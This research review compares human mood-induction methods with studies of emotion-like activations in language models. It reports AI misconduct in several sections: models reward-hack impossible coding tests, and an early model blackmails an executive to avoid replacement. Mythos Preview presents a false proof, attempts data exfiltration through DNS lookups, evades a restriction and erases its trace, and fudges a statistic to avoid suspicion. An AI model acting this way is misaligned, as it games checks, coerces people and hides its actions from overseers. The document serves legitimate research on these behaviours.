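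Anagram tasks add a standard that participants cannot reach. In *Distress Response to the Failure to an Insoluble Anagrams Task*, students saw 30 strings of five or six letters for 20 seconds each, and half of the strings had no solution. The experimenter had told them that people solve 50% to 60% on average and that the result would be a good indicator of academic and career success. After each answer, the screen showed "correct" or "incorrect". This feedback was true, but a student who solved every solvable anagram would have scored only 50%, the bottom of the stated average range. The students then rated their distress from 0 to 10. At the debriefing, none said they had realised that the standard was out of reach.

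Some experimenters combine unsolvable tasks with social provocation. *Joy and compassion as prosocial antidotes to aggression* describes a protocol in which the participant works on a mixture of easy, difficult and unsolvable anagrams beside the experimenter's accomplice. The accomplice gets only solvable anagrams, finishes quickly, clicks a pen and makes condescending remarks. This reliably provokes anger, but the anger may be as much about the accomplice as about the anagrams.

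*The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* points out that giving up may be the right response to a task that nobody can solve, which makes it an unreliable measure of discouragement. Its solution is to use solvable anagrams, allow too little time for most of them, and lift the time limit on a few without warning. A participant who is slow on those few has stopped trying even though trying would have worked.

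The same problem arises with language models. A model that calls an impossible coding task impossible is behaving well, whatever its state. Its next attempt at a solvable task would be better evidence of whether the failure had affected it.

### Rewards withheld at the last moment

Computer games let an experimenter control when the obstacle appears. *Frustrative nonreward*, a review of a century of research on missing rewards, concludes that people report more frustration when something blocks a reward than when the reward fails to arrive or they lose it, especially when they were close to getting it. A common method is to make the buttons stop working. In *The effect of obstructed action efficacy on reward-based decision-making in healthy adolescents* (2021), Harlé, Ho and colleagues intermittently blocked the buttons in a card game that 45 adolescents played in a brain scanner.

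Eben, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Escalating frustration*, separated closeness to the reward from the effort already made. Their 32 participants had to complete a picture of a two-euro coin, earning each missing quarter by indicating which way arrows pointed. The program supplied up to three quarters without a trial. At points fixed in advance, it told participants that they had been too slow and blocked the coin. Someone who was blocked one quarter short might therefore have done one trial or four. Participants reported more frustration when they were closer to the reward and when they had made more effort.

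Electrodes over the muscles used for frowning and smiling did not support this, as they detected no difference between wins and losses. People also took longer to confirm that they had been blocked when they were close to the reward. This slowing fits their ratings of surprise better than it fits frustration, to which researchers usually attribute faster, more forceful responses. The sensors meant to record how hard people pressed did not work properly. Eben and colleagues conclude that a blocked reward does not necessarily lead to behavioural or bodily signs of negative emotion.

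Participants rated their frustration only at the end, while looking at pictures of the different stages. Anyone shown a picture of a coin with one quarter missing can infer that this stage was the frustrating one. The ratings may therefore reflect a reasonable inference about which stage would be frustrating rather than a memory of feeling frustrated. A language model could make the same inference.

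Other experiments did find changes in the body and in behaviour. In *Persistent Frustration-Induced Reconfigurations of Brain Networks Predict Individual Differences in Irritability*, participants played a game twice, and the second version withheld rewards. In that version, they reported more frustration, responded faster after accurate cues and made more errors after misleading ones. Their pulse rate peaked during the task. But the frustrating version always came second, so practice could explain the faster responses. Effort could also have raised their pulse.

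A manipulation check can also reveal the emotion being studied. *The Stressful Experience of Goal Orientations Under Frustration* used a severely malfunctioning mouse and afterwards asked people how annoyed and disappointed they were about the malfunctioning mouse. This question included both the emotion and its cause, although the event had involved no mention of emotion.

### Do the emotion vectors respond to events?

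Researchers can read a model's activations without relying on its self-reports, much as they can measure a person's pulse. This helps only if the emotion vectors respond to events as well as to emotion words.

To test this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 user messages, each meant to suggest an emotion without naming it. One user has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice ("desperate"). Another has a burglar at the door and a phone that is almost dead ("afraid"). Some messages come close to naming the feeling. One user says "I feel terrible" and another wants to scream. The reading for the intended emotion was generally high at the last token before the model's answer. All 12 messages also raised the reading for "loving", probably because the model was about to write a kind reply.

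Messages about Tylenol that differ only in the dose are a stricter test, because the user's tone can't explain the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* gives the range as 500 to 16,000 milligrams, which runs from a safe dose to a lethal one. As the dose increased, the reading for "afraid" rose and the reading for "calm" fell.

Another test checked whether a reading outlasts its cause. A user says her marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes a party for her tenth anniversary in the same words either way. In the model's later layers, the "happy" reading stayed higher after "good" than after "hard" throughout the description. The difference was small by the end of the description but grew again just before the model's answer.

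These tests show that the vectors depend on what a message means, but they are not mood inductions, because the overdose and the eviction happen to the user. A vector that measured danger rather than fear would also pass the test with numerical prompts, because a dose of 16,000 milligrams is both more frightening and more dangerous than one of 500.

### Cheating on impossible code

The coding experiments are different because the model itself faces the difficulty. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one, Claude had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. After more failures, it identified a mathematical property shared by all the lists in the tests and used it to write a shortcut that passed the tests but gave wrong answers for lists in general.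 Researchers call this reward hacking because the model earns the reward without doing the task.

The reading for "desperate" was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, jumped when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut had passed the tests. One would expect the same pattern from a person, and no user had rejected an answer or expressed disappointment. But the model comments on its own progress as it works, and a transcript full of failed attempts might well raise the reading as a story about them would.

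The researchers used steering to test whether the "desperate" vector affects what the model does. The model cheated in about 5% to 70% of cases, depending on how strongly they suppressed or added the vector. Adding "calm" made it cheat less. The lower rates matter most for the question of induction, because the task was still impossible in those runs and only the activations had changed.

Suppressing "calm" and adding "desperate" increased the model's cheating equally, but they affected its writing differently. With "calm" suppressed, the model produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. With "desperate" added, its reasoning in some cases stayed composed and methodical. If the model had only been continuing a desperate tone, it should have sounded desperate. These cases are better evidence than any of the questionnaire scores that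 an emotion-like effect can work through something other than tone.

The same vector had a similar effect in a test that involved no code. An early version of the model, working as an email assistant, learned that a company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this rate to 72%, and steering the other way lowered it to zero. The released version of the model rarely resorts to blackmail.

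### 847 commands without an answer

Later in April 2026, Anthropic published similar observations of a stronger model in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to prove an algebraic inequality that was unprovable as stated. It quickly noticed that the problem left something unspecified but tried anyway, writing "ugh" and "I'm stuck" several times. The "desperate" reading rose steadily and stayed high even after the model claimed to have given up.

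The reading dropped when the model settled on a trivial special case, with the free variables set to zero. The model tried 56 versions of that idea, and the reading jumped again when it briefly doubted that the idea would work. The readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

In the other episode, the model needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output. The model tried 847 times. It wrote results into file names, connected to network ports and tried to send information out through internet address lookups. "Frustrated" peaked during the first dozen commands, while "desperate" rose gradually over the rest. "Sorry" rose near the end, when the model was drafting and redrafting an apology.

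A silent tool can obstruct the model without adding any judgment of its work to the transcript. But the model wrote code comments such as "# This is getting desperate", which then stayed in the transcript, much as Gemma's expressions of frustration had. The published curves average the readings over 2,000 tokens, so they can't show whether the "desperate" reading rose before the model first used the word or because of it. Nobody has reported removing these comments to see what happens to the curve, as Soligo and colleagues did with Gemma's earlier answers.

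The system card also describes a case much like the reversed mouse. In roughly one in 10,000 training transcripts, the model set out to write a certain word or number and wrote a different one. It noticed the mistake, tried again and made it again, with growing signs of anger and distress. Anthropic averaged the readings over 40 such cases. "Stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose at the first wrong answer and stayed high until the model recovered, while "safe", "content" and "calm" fell and then returned. The goal in these cases is achievable, but the model keeps writing something other than what it intended, and no one has told it that it failed.

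These are observations of particular transcripts rather than experiments. Testing the effect of an obstacle would require giving copies of the same model the same question, some with a working tool, some with a tool that returns nothing, and perhaps some with a slow tool that eventually returns a result. Anthropic still had a practical reason to look at the readings, because it sometimes used signs of negative affect to find and fix badly framed tasks in its training.

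### Eight ways to comment on the same impossible task

Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, kept the obstacle constant and varied what the user said about it. The main model was Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary computer. Each of four coding tasks set an unsatisfiable constraint, such as finding the largest number in any list in a fixed time, however long the list. After the model's first attempt, the user reported the test results and added one of eight comments. The model then answered twice more. Usman ran each comment 20 times and searched the final answers for words that signal honesty about the problem or the use of a shortcut:

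| Comment | Honest wording | Shortcut wording | Passed all visible tests but not all hidden ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Encouragement | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shame | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Threat | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pressure | 0 | 11 | 3 |

The "pressure" comment that appeared to make the model cheat also included permission to take a narrow shortcut and a statement that only the visible tests mattered that day. Usman says explicit permission had a stronger effect than stress in general. The "shame" comment produced no shortcut wording, although it was the most emotional comment and the closest to false feedback, since it described the model as having already failed where others had no trouble.

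The counting method further weakens the result. The list of shortcut phrases included "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests", which both appear in the pressure comment, so a model that repeated the user's words would count as taking a shortcut. The honesty list included "cannot" and "general case", which the calm and curious comments contain. This is a literal demand characteristic, because the prompt supplies the words that the experimenter counts.

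The measure that doesn't depend on wording compares results on visible and hidden tests, and three cases in 20 is not reliably different from none. In several conditions the model also passed every hidden test in a quarter to nearly half of the runs, which should not happen on impossible tasks. The tests evidently checked the answers but not the constraint, so a model could pass by violating it.

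Usman also compared the model's activations after each comment with its activations after the calm comment. Urgency changed the activations most and pressure least, although pressure had by far the largest effect on wording. The directions for approval and urgency were almost the same. Adding the pressure direction raised the probability of choosing a shortcut from 52% to 59% in a version of Qwen with 2 billion parameters, but lowered it from 16% to 12% in the smaller model. That test had only four questions, so neither result means much.

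Every condition used an impossible task, so the experiment can't measure the effect of impossibility. It does show that a sentence about the obstacle can easily have a larger effect than the obstacle itself. Measuring the effect of impossibility would also require a solvable version of each task with the same comments.

### An emotion, or a situation with few options left?

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has functional emotions, which they define as patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people in an emotional state and caused by internal representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that the model feels anything. Nicole Rust, in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, compares functional emotions to a laptop's memory, which stores and retrieves information without experiencing a recollection. In her example of a useful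 functional emotion, the representation of "desperate" became active when Claude noticed that it had used much of its computing budget, and the model decided to work more efficiently.

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) explains the same readings differently. On her account, the model represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. It then does what usually follows in such a situation. An agent running out of options takes extreme measures because agents in texts tend to do so in that situation. The emotion vectors still respond because people describe such situations with words like "desperate", but they pick up a side effect of the situation, not the cause of the behaviour.

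Her argument starts from how the vectors were made. Averaging over stories about desperate characters captures whatever the stories have in common, which includes dwindling options as well as desperation. Steering doesn't separate the two either, since adding a direction that correlates with "few options left" may simply lead the model to represent its options as few.

Peiris's best example is the proof episode. The "desperate" vector fell when the model found an approach, rose when that approach seemed likely to fail, and gave way to "satisfied" at the end, although the proof was wrong. Peiris finds satisfaction odd here because the model had achieved nothing. If the vectors track the situation, each change makes sense, since the model had gone from being stuck to presenting finished work.

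This is less of a problem for functional emotions than Peiris suggests. People are satisfied when they believe they have succeeded, so a student who hands in a wrong proof may leave the exam happy. People can also feel relief after cheating successfully. Goldenberg and Gross explain that emotions arise from appraisal, a person's evaluation of whether a situation matters to her and whether she can control it. An emotion should therefore reflect the situation as the subject sees it, and much of what Peiris offers as an alternative to emotion is part of the standard account of how emotion begins.

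Peiris's second piece of evidence comes from a different part of the system card. When Mythos Preview worked as an agent with access to tools, positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more likely and negative ones made them less likely. Yet desperation, which is negative, came before reward hacking. The vector for "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as the one for "paranoia". She thinks both put the model into a situation that calls for care, and that the emotional account has no single explanation for all these results.

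Defenders can reply that nobody expects all unpleasant emotions to have the same effect. Goldenberg and Gross point out that fear makes people avoid things, while anger makes them confront things. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same kind of difference in the blackmail test. Suppressing "nervous" made blackmail more common, as though it removed a hesitation. Moderate "anger" also made it more common, but under strong "anger" the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. A furious person might do that, and an explanation based only on the number of options left would not obviously predict it. Peiris objects, rightly, that one can always find an emotion to fit a behaviour afterwards. The defenders' reply would be much stronger if someone had written down the prediction about anger beforehand.

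She also argues that a model driven by desperation should have sounded desperate while it cheated, but people can act on desperation while sounding calm. She later writes that steering with desperation changed the style of the output but not the behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues reported the reverse.

Goldenberg and Gross, both psychologists, doubt functional emotions for other reasons. The same human emotion involves different brain activity on different occasions, so a single consistent direction for fear looks to them more like knowledge of a concept than like fear. This objection is not decisive, because averaging over 1,200 stories would produce one direction even if the individual cases varied a good deal. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and nobody has shown that the vectors reorganise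 a model's processing in this way. They say that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, but which earlier tokens a model attends to depends on its activations, so researchers could measure whether a desperate model attends to less of its context.

### The test that Peiris proposes

Anthropic studied some episodes with emotion vectors and others with sparse autoencoder features, which are patterns that an algorithm finds in the activations without being given a list of emotions. In two of the episodes studied with these features, Mythos Preview hid what it had done. In one, it wrote code that got around a restriction and then erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval to make a result look less suspicious. The features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active. The system card does not give emotion readings for these two episodes.

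Peiris wants Anthropic to apply the emotion vectors to these episodes. If the readings stay flat while the concealment features are active, a monitor for desperation would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour. This is worth checking, and the data probably already exist. But flat readings would not show that the desperation in the failed coding tasks is something other than an emotion. People often conceal things calmly, and their anger at a broken mouse is still an emotion.

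Her other proposal, which is more useful for frustration tasks, is to examine the failure transcripts with the autoencoder features and see whether those connected with reward hacking become active before, during or after the rise in "desperate". If they become active before or during the rise, she argues, desperation accompanies the hack rather than causing it. In the coding example, the "desperate" reading was already rising after each failure, before the model considered the shortcut, which slightly favours the emotional account. But a feature for "no way forward" might have been rising too, and the order of events can't distinguish the effects of two features that rise together.

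The human experiments suggest a way to test whether "desperate" registers more than how many options remain. Eben and colleagues' participants always faced the same obstacle, a blocked coin, but were more frustrated when they were closer to completing it. An experimenter could likewise leave a model with no way forward on two tasks, one nearly finished and one barely begun. If "desperate" registers only how many options remain, it should be equally high in both. A higher reading on the nearly finished task would be hard to explain by narrowing options alone, although Peiris could still reply that being close to a goal is part of the situation.

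## Unfair offers and social exclusion

In the ultimatum game, another player offers the subject a small share of a sum of money, and in Cyberball, a ball-tossing game, the other players leave the subject out. Both involve mistreatment by others, unlike an impossible task, which can make people angry even when nobody has wronged them. The games are event-based and easy to describe to a language model in a few lines of text. They are also so famous that a model's training data almost certainly includes descriptions of how people react to them.

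### Two dollars out of ten

Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game has 10 dollars and offers the responder 2. If she accepts, he keeps the other 8. If she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Rejecting it costs her 2 dollars, and when the two play only once, she can't earn the money back by teaching him to be more generous. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

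In the ultimatum game, people reject about half of all offers of 20% or less, according to *Does interoceptive awareness affect the ability to regulate unfair treatment by others?* Sreedhar and Chilton (2024), in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, cite a rejection rate of 90% for 10% offers. Proposers seem to expect this. *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* reports that they tend to offer between 30% and 50%, however large the sum.

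The usual explanation is that a low offer insults the responder and she rejects it out of anger. *Heartbeat and Economic Decisions*, a study of stress in the game, describes two earlier studies that support the first part of this explanation. Pillutla and Murnighan (1996) used open-ended questions, and Bosman and colleagues had responders rate the intensity of nine emotions. In both studies, lower offers came with stronger negative emotions. People who had expected a better offer also felt worse. Open-ended questions have an advantage over a list of emotions because the responder has to choose her own words for her reaction.

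Other researchers have looked for the reaction in the brain and the body. Sanfey and colleagues (2003) ran the best-known brain-imaging experiment on responders. Meta-analyses of such experiments find that unfair offers activate the insula and the amygdala, which are related to emotion, but also regions related to deliberate thought and to reward. Van 't Wout and colleagues (2006) measured skin conductance instead. However, people can apparently reject an unfair offer without much bodily arousal. *On the relationship between emotional state and abnormal unfairness sensitivity* found that alcohol-dependent participants with stronger skin responses accepted fewer unfair offers, but healthy controls showed no such relationship.

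Rejection alone is weak evidence of anger. A responder may reject 2 dollars calmly, on principle or because accepting would damage her self-respect. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes that responders also often reject extremely generous offers, which can seem manipulative. Responders reject unfair offers less often when they believe a computer made the offer, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. The money is the same whether a person or a computer offers it, so responders must be reacting partly to the person.

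### The offer as a cause and the game as a measure

Psychologists use the ultimatum game in two ways that are easy to confuse. When they use it as an induction, the unfair offer is the event that changes the responder's affect. A fair offer serves as the control, and ratings or skin conductance show whether affect changed. When they use it as a measure, they first change people's mood some other way, then make everyone the same offers and count the rejections.

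Harlé and Sanfey (2007) used the ultimatum game to measure the effects of mood, and found that sad responders rejected more unfair offers than neutral or happy ones. Moretti and di Pellegrino (2010) found that disgust increased rejections further. In *Influences of State and Trait Affect on Behavior, Feedback-Related Negativity, and P3b*, Riepl, Mussel and colleagues (2016) induced moods with short film clips, and happy participants accepted more of the very unfair offers. *Music-induced Mood Biases Decision Strategies during the Ultimatum Game* did the same with music.

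The game has an advantage over a mood rating as a measure, because a participant who wanted to please the experimenter would have to guess that a sad film should make her turn down money, and then lose the money by acting on that guess. But the results don't show whether an unfair offer changes anyone's mood, because all participants received the same offers. The offers also provoke anger, so sad responders may reject more because a low offer makes them angrier than it makes other people, or because they are just as angry and care less about the money.

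### Left out of a ball game

In Cyberball, the subject controls one of three on-screen figures who throw a ball to each other. She believes that people control the other two, but a program does. In the exclusion condition, she gets a few throws at the start, or none, and then watches the other two play. She loses no money and has no decision to make in response. People become sad and angry in as few as six rounds, according to *Computational Psychiatry in Borderline Personality Disorder* (2017).

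*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies, totalling 11,869 participants, and found that ostracism had an average effect of more than 1.4 standard deviations. The effect was similar for men and women, across ages and countries, and for longer and shorter games. The figure combines effects on mood with reactions to other people and ratings of basic needs such as belonging and control. The needs ratings may not reflect feelings, since a player who has received no throws for several minutes may rate her belonging as low simply to describe the game accurately.

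Exclusion affects people even when they know the other players are simulated. Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) reported that exclusion by a computer is enough to lower people's ratings of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) stress that the participants knew they had no real social ties to the other players.

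This need not conflict with the ultimatum game, where people are more willing to accept a low offer from a computer than from a person. Rejecting an offer punishes the proposer, and there is little point in punishing a program, so responders may be more annoyed by a computer's low offer than their acceptance suggests. Excluded players in Cyberball have no way to punish anyone, so the game measures only how they say they feel.

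One theory holds that the initial distress of exclusion is automatic and that circumstances affect only how people recover from it. Hartgerink and colleagues found little support for this, since circumstances changed both immediate and later reactions. How people interpret the game also affects how they feel. For example, people with borderline personality disorder still reported some negative emotion when they received the ball more often than any other player.

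The effect can outlast the session. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* found that excluded participants still reported a worse impact of the experiment several hours after leaving the laboratory, even though the researchers had debriefed them. Participants who were only playing along would have had little reason to continue, but they would also have known what the experiment was about. An indirect test of self-esteem showed no effect of exclusion, but the test has a poor reputation and may have failed to detect one.

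### Sadness first, then the offer

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study to combine emotion induction with the ultimatum game in language models, and it follows Harlé and Sanfey's design. The researchers induced sadness or disgust in several models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, then had them play the responder. The pots ranged from 5 to 15 dollars, and the models responded to every whole-dollar offer below half, for a total of 47 splits. They had to accept or reject each offer with a single word.

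Tak and colleagues induced the emotions in two ways. They prompted the model to pretend to be a person feeling the emotion and gave examples of what such a person would say, which is close to Velten's procedure. They also steered the model with an emotion vector. Sadness and disgust increased rejections in most of the models, as they do in people. The exception was a version of Olmo that does not reason before answering, where the effect was weaker or reversed.

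This experiment uses the game to measure the effects of an induced emotion, comparing a model with the emotion to the same model without it. The prompt or the vector induced the sadness before the model saw any offer, so the experiment does not show whether an offer of 2 dollars out of 10 changes anything in a model that was neutral to begin with.

The study also lacks fair offers, so a sad model that rejects an unfair split may be reacting to the unfairness or may have become more likely to refuse any offer. A prompt for fear made one Qwen model reject every gamble that involved a possible loss. But sadness also made the reasoning models give away more money when they could divide it as they liked, which a general tendency to refuse would not produce. Including a few equal splits would have shown whether sad models reject fair offers too.

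The models' written reasoning differed between the two methods. In the published examples, which come from other tasks, a model with the emotional prompt wrote that it was supposed to be angry or afraid and worked out what such a person would choose. Simulators in the early tests of Velten's procedure did much the same. A model steered towards fear wrote "I'm shaking" while choosing between two sums of money. Steering removes the instruction to pretend, but the model still writes emotional words in its reasoning before it decides. When Tak and colleagues steered only the reasoning and not the final answer, choices in several tasks shifted by similar amounts.

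Tak and colleagues suspect that the result is so consistent because the game and its emotional effects are well represented in the training data. Their other results fit that suspicion fairly well. In a less famous finding, angry people recommend less welfare for someone in need, but the models often recommended more when steered or prompted towards anger. However, the anger vector may also have captured something closer to moral outrage on behalf of the needy, as Tak and colleagues suggest. If so, the mismatch would be better evidence about the vector than about the training data.

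### Rating one's feelings about somebody else's share

Two studies from 2025 had models watch an unfair split in which they had no share, then asked them how they felt. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a third-party punishment game in which one player divides 30 points with another, who has to accept. The observer has 10 points and can give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. The splits ranged from 15:15 to 20:10.

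A group of 1,017 people and 1,017 copies of each of four models rated their valence and arousal from −100 to 100 after seeing each split and again after deciding. The scales don't name an emotion, so they don't suggest a word such as "angry" to the subject. The models reported more negative feelings after unfair splits than people did, and punished more often. The last column comes from a further experiment in which Liu and colleagues left out the emotion question in some runs.

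| | Valence after an unfair split, compared with people | Correlation between valence and punishment | Effect of the emotion question on punishment, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | −0.19 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 points lower | −0.10 | Much larger |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 points lower | −0.44 | Larger |
| o3-mini | 26 points lower | −0.73 | About the same |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48 points lower | −0.62 | Larger |

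People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rate jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14, which is only slightly unfair, and then stayed high. Price also affected the models less. Liu and colleagues compare this pattern to a learned rule that one should punish unfairness, and a model can follow such a rule without anger.

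The further experiment showed that both people and models punished more when they had to rate their emotions first. This result is too weak to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that models use an emotion-like state to decide, rather than merely a pattern inherited from the training text. A model that has just written a valence of −70 still has that angry rating in its context when it chooses, and punishing is consistent with it. Soligo and colleagues found the same kind of dependence on earlier output when they hid Gemma's previous answers. Asking about emotions also implies that feelings should matter to the decision. To check whether any task on the rating grid would have the same effect on people, Liu and colleagues gave some participants arithmetic problems on it, and these did not. They report no result from this control for the models.

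The ratings may reflect the profile each copy of the model was given rather than the model itself. Each profile came from one of the human participants and included that person's scores for emotional reactivity, depression and sensitivity to injustice. A model told that it is a 23-year-old who reacts strongly to injustice should report strong reactions to it. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment without the profiles, the models' pattern was less similar to that of people.

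Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller version with five models and 54 people in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*. Punishment was associated with lower valence and higher arousal in people and in most of the models, while Qwen-2.5 stayed close to neutral and rarely punished. However, the instructions indicated which offers were unfair by explaining that a split of 15 dollars each may be fair and that "other allocations are not absolutely fair". The model also wrote its first rating, its choice and its second rating in a single line, so the relief it reported after punishing came only a few words after the decision.

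In both studies, one stranger cheated another and nothing happened to the model itself. As a mood induction, this is more like showing people a film than having them fail a test, though people can get angry watching someone else be cheated. An experiment in which the model was offered an unfair share would be closer to the ultimatum game.

### Behaviour and activations without a rating

Researchers can avoid the rating altogether by looking at what a model accepts. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus*, did this with a standard formula from economics, which describes how much a player values an outcome when she dislikes inequality:

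*U* = own payoff − *α* × (amount by which the other player gets more) − *β* × (amount by which the other player gets less)

Economists call *α* envy and *β* guilt. If the responder accepts 2 dollars out of 10, the proposer gets 6 dollars more than she does, so accepting is worth 2 − 6*α* to her. Rejecting is worth nothing, so she should reject the offer if her *α* is above one third. A player who accepts 1 dollar out of 10 must have an *α* below one eighth, because 1 − 8*α* has to be positive. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates *α* from the lowest offer that a model accepts in more than half of 100 runs.

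Ross and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and analysed the six that could correctly calculate the payoffs. Most had a lower envy parameter than people, so they accepted offers that people tend to reject. These results describe old models, and the study didn't measure emotion. Llama 2 13B rejected every offer, which gave it an enormous envy parameter but doesn't show that it was angry. If it also rejected equal splits, envy can't explain its choices, because the formula subtracts nothing when both players get the same amount.

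The low envy seems odd given the harsh punishment that Liu and colleagues observed a year later. If unfairness made models angry, they would presumably react most strongly when they were the victims. Training a model to be helpful and fair could explain why it readily gives up its own money but defends a stranger's share. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies used mostly different models and nobody seems to have tested the same model on both games under the same conditions.

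The condition in which Liu and colleagues did not mention emotion comes closest to a measurement without a rating, but it records only whether the model punished. No one appears to have published an experiment measuring a model's activations after an unfair offer, which Liu and colleagues suggest for future research. This would be easy with any model whose activations researchers can read, but a high reading for "angry" would need a control, because Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors also respond to other people's troubles. The reading might therefore rise whenever a text describes someone being unfair.

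### Cyberball with simulated people

Researchers seem to have used Cyberball with language models only in simulations of people. Dong and colleagues used Llama-3-70B to run 20 agents with names, ages, occupations and personalities. In each 12-throw game, excluded agents got the ball only in the first two rounds, and included agents got a third of the throws. The agents then filled in a questionnaire about belonging, control, self-esteem, meaningful existence and mood.

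The researchers compared several versions of the software around the model. In the simplest, excluded and included agents gave similar answers to most of the questions. The excluded agents' mood was lower in a version that stores emotions as numbers, updates them after each event and lets them fade. Exclusion lowered most of the ratings, as it does in people, only in a version where the agents reflected on their own image and on how others saw them. When agents instead imagined future scenes, they tended to picture the others throwing them the ball, and their mood improved.

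These results mostly show what the added software does, since it is programmed to lower an agent's mood score after bad events. The simplest version is more interesting because it is the closest to an unassisted model, and the famous effect largely failed to appear in it. Llama-3-70B's training data probably included descriptions of Cyberball, so training on descriptions of an experiment is evidently not enough to reproduce its results. However, the missing effect is not strong evidence that exclusion doesn't affect models, since there were only 20 agents and they were playing characters.

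Dong and colleagues also had ten agents watch others exclude a player. All ten expressed sympathy in interviews, but their emotion scores hardly changed, perhaps because they treated the game as an experiment. When the agents joined the game, nine first threw the ball to the excluded player. After the other players excluded the agents too, eight threw it to those players, and most gave group harmony or acceptance as the reason. A person might well do the same, but a model might also do it by following the usual pattern of such stories.

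### Money that a model cannot spend

Both games assume that the subject wants something. Rejecting 2 dollars costs a person money she could have spent, and exclusion hurts her because she wants other people to accept her. It is doubtful that a language model wants either money or acceptance. When Tak and colleagues asked an unsteered Qwen model whether it preferred 20 or 30 dollars, it reasoned at length that an AI cannot receive money and that "indifferent" was probably the correct answer.

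Dong and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with another classic experiment, in which people are paid $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring task was fun. The money had little effect on their agents, so the researchers had to add a rule to the prompt that an activity is worth doing only if it is meaningful or pays an appropriate amount. The agents then responded to payment, but the researchers had supplied the goal themselves.

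Other prompts only state that the money is real. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) offers the responder tokens that "have real monetary value" and tells the model that it is taking part in an economic experiment called the Ultimatum Game. A model given this name can recall what people typically do with low offers, including the 50% rejection rate, before it processes the offer. Sreedhar and Chilton also gave GPT-4 the name of the game, along with a fair or greedy personality and an instruction to write down a strategy before the first offer, so a rejection only carried out that strategy.

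*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) argues that a machine's rejection of an offer lacks social meaning because it does not enforce a norm. That may be right about the rejection, but it doesn't settle whether the offer affected the model.

An unfair offer would be a better test if it concerned something the model needs for its task, such as the computing budget in Rust's example. An experimenter could give the model a task that needs about 4,000 tokens and have it share a budget of 10,000 with another agent, which proposes to keep 8,000 and leave the model 2,000. In a second copy of the conversation, an automatic scheduler would assign the model the same 2,000 tokens. The model would be equally short of tokens in both, so a higher reading for "angry" in the first would have to come from the other agent's behaviour. The prompt would contain neither dollars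 nor the name of the game.

A similar test could use exclusion. A model working in a team of agents might find that the others answer each other's messages but no longer answer its own. In the control condition, the messaging system would be down for everyone. In both conditions the model lacks information it needs. If the readings were the same, the model would probably be reacting to the missing information, as Mythos Preview may have done when its tool returned nothing.

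## How strongly the procedures work when compared

The effect sizes for individual procedures come from separate groups of studies, so ranking the procedures by them would be a mistake. Exclusion in Cyberball has an average effect of more than 1.4 standard deviations, but that figure includes ratings of belonging and control. The effect of 1.22 for positive film clips is relative to neutral clips, whereas the 0.48 rise in positive affect after success on a rigged test is relative to the same people before the test. Several meta-analyses have put different procedures on a common scale. They found that most procedures change how people rate their mood, but their results differ on which procedure works best.

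### Which procedures change ratings most

Westermann and colleagues covered inductions of elated and depressed mood in adults without psychiatric disorders. On average, mood changed by about one standard deviation compared with control procedures, according to Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues. Seven of the procedures compare as follows:

| Procedure | Effect on positive mood | Effect on negative mood | Does the subject meet the name of the mood? |
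|---|---|---|---|
| Film or story, with an instruction to enter the mood | Largest | Largest | Yes |
| Film or story alone | Larger than all those below | About the same as those below | No |
| Imagination | Much smaller | About the same as film alone | Usually |
| Velten statements | Much smaller | About the same as film alone | Yes |
| Music | Much smaller | About the same as film alone | Only if the instructions name it |
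| Social interaction | Much smaller | About the same as film alone | No |
| False feedback | Much smaller | About the same as film alone | No |

False feedback never names an emotion, yet it lowered people's mood about as much as Velten's statements did. An experimenter can therefore induce a low mood nearly as well by making something bad happen as by describing how it feels. For inducing a good mood, telling people that they did well is much less effective than showing them a comedy.

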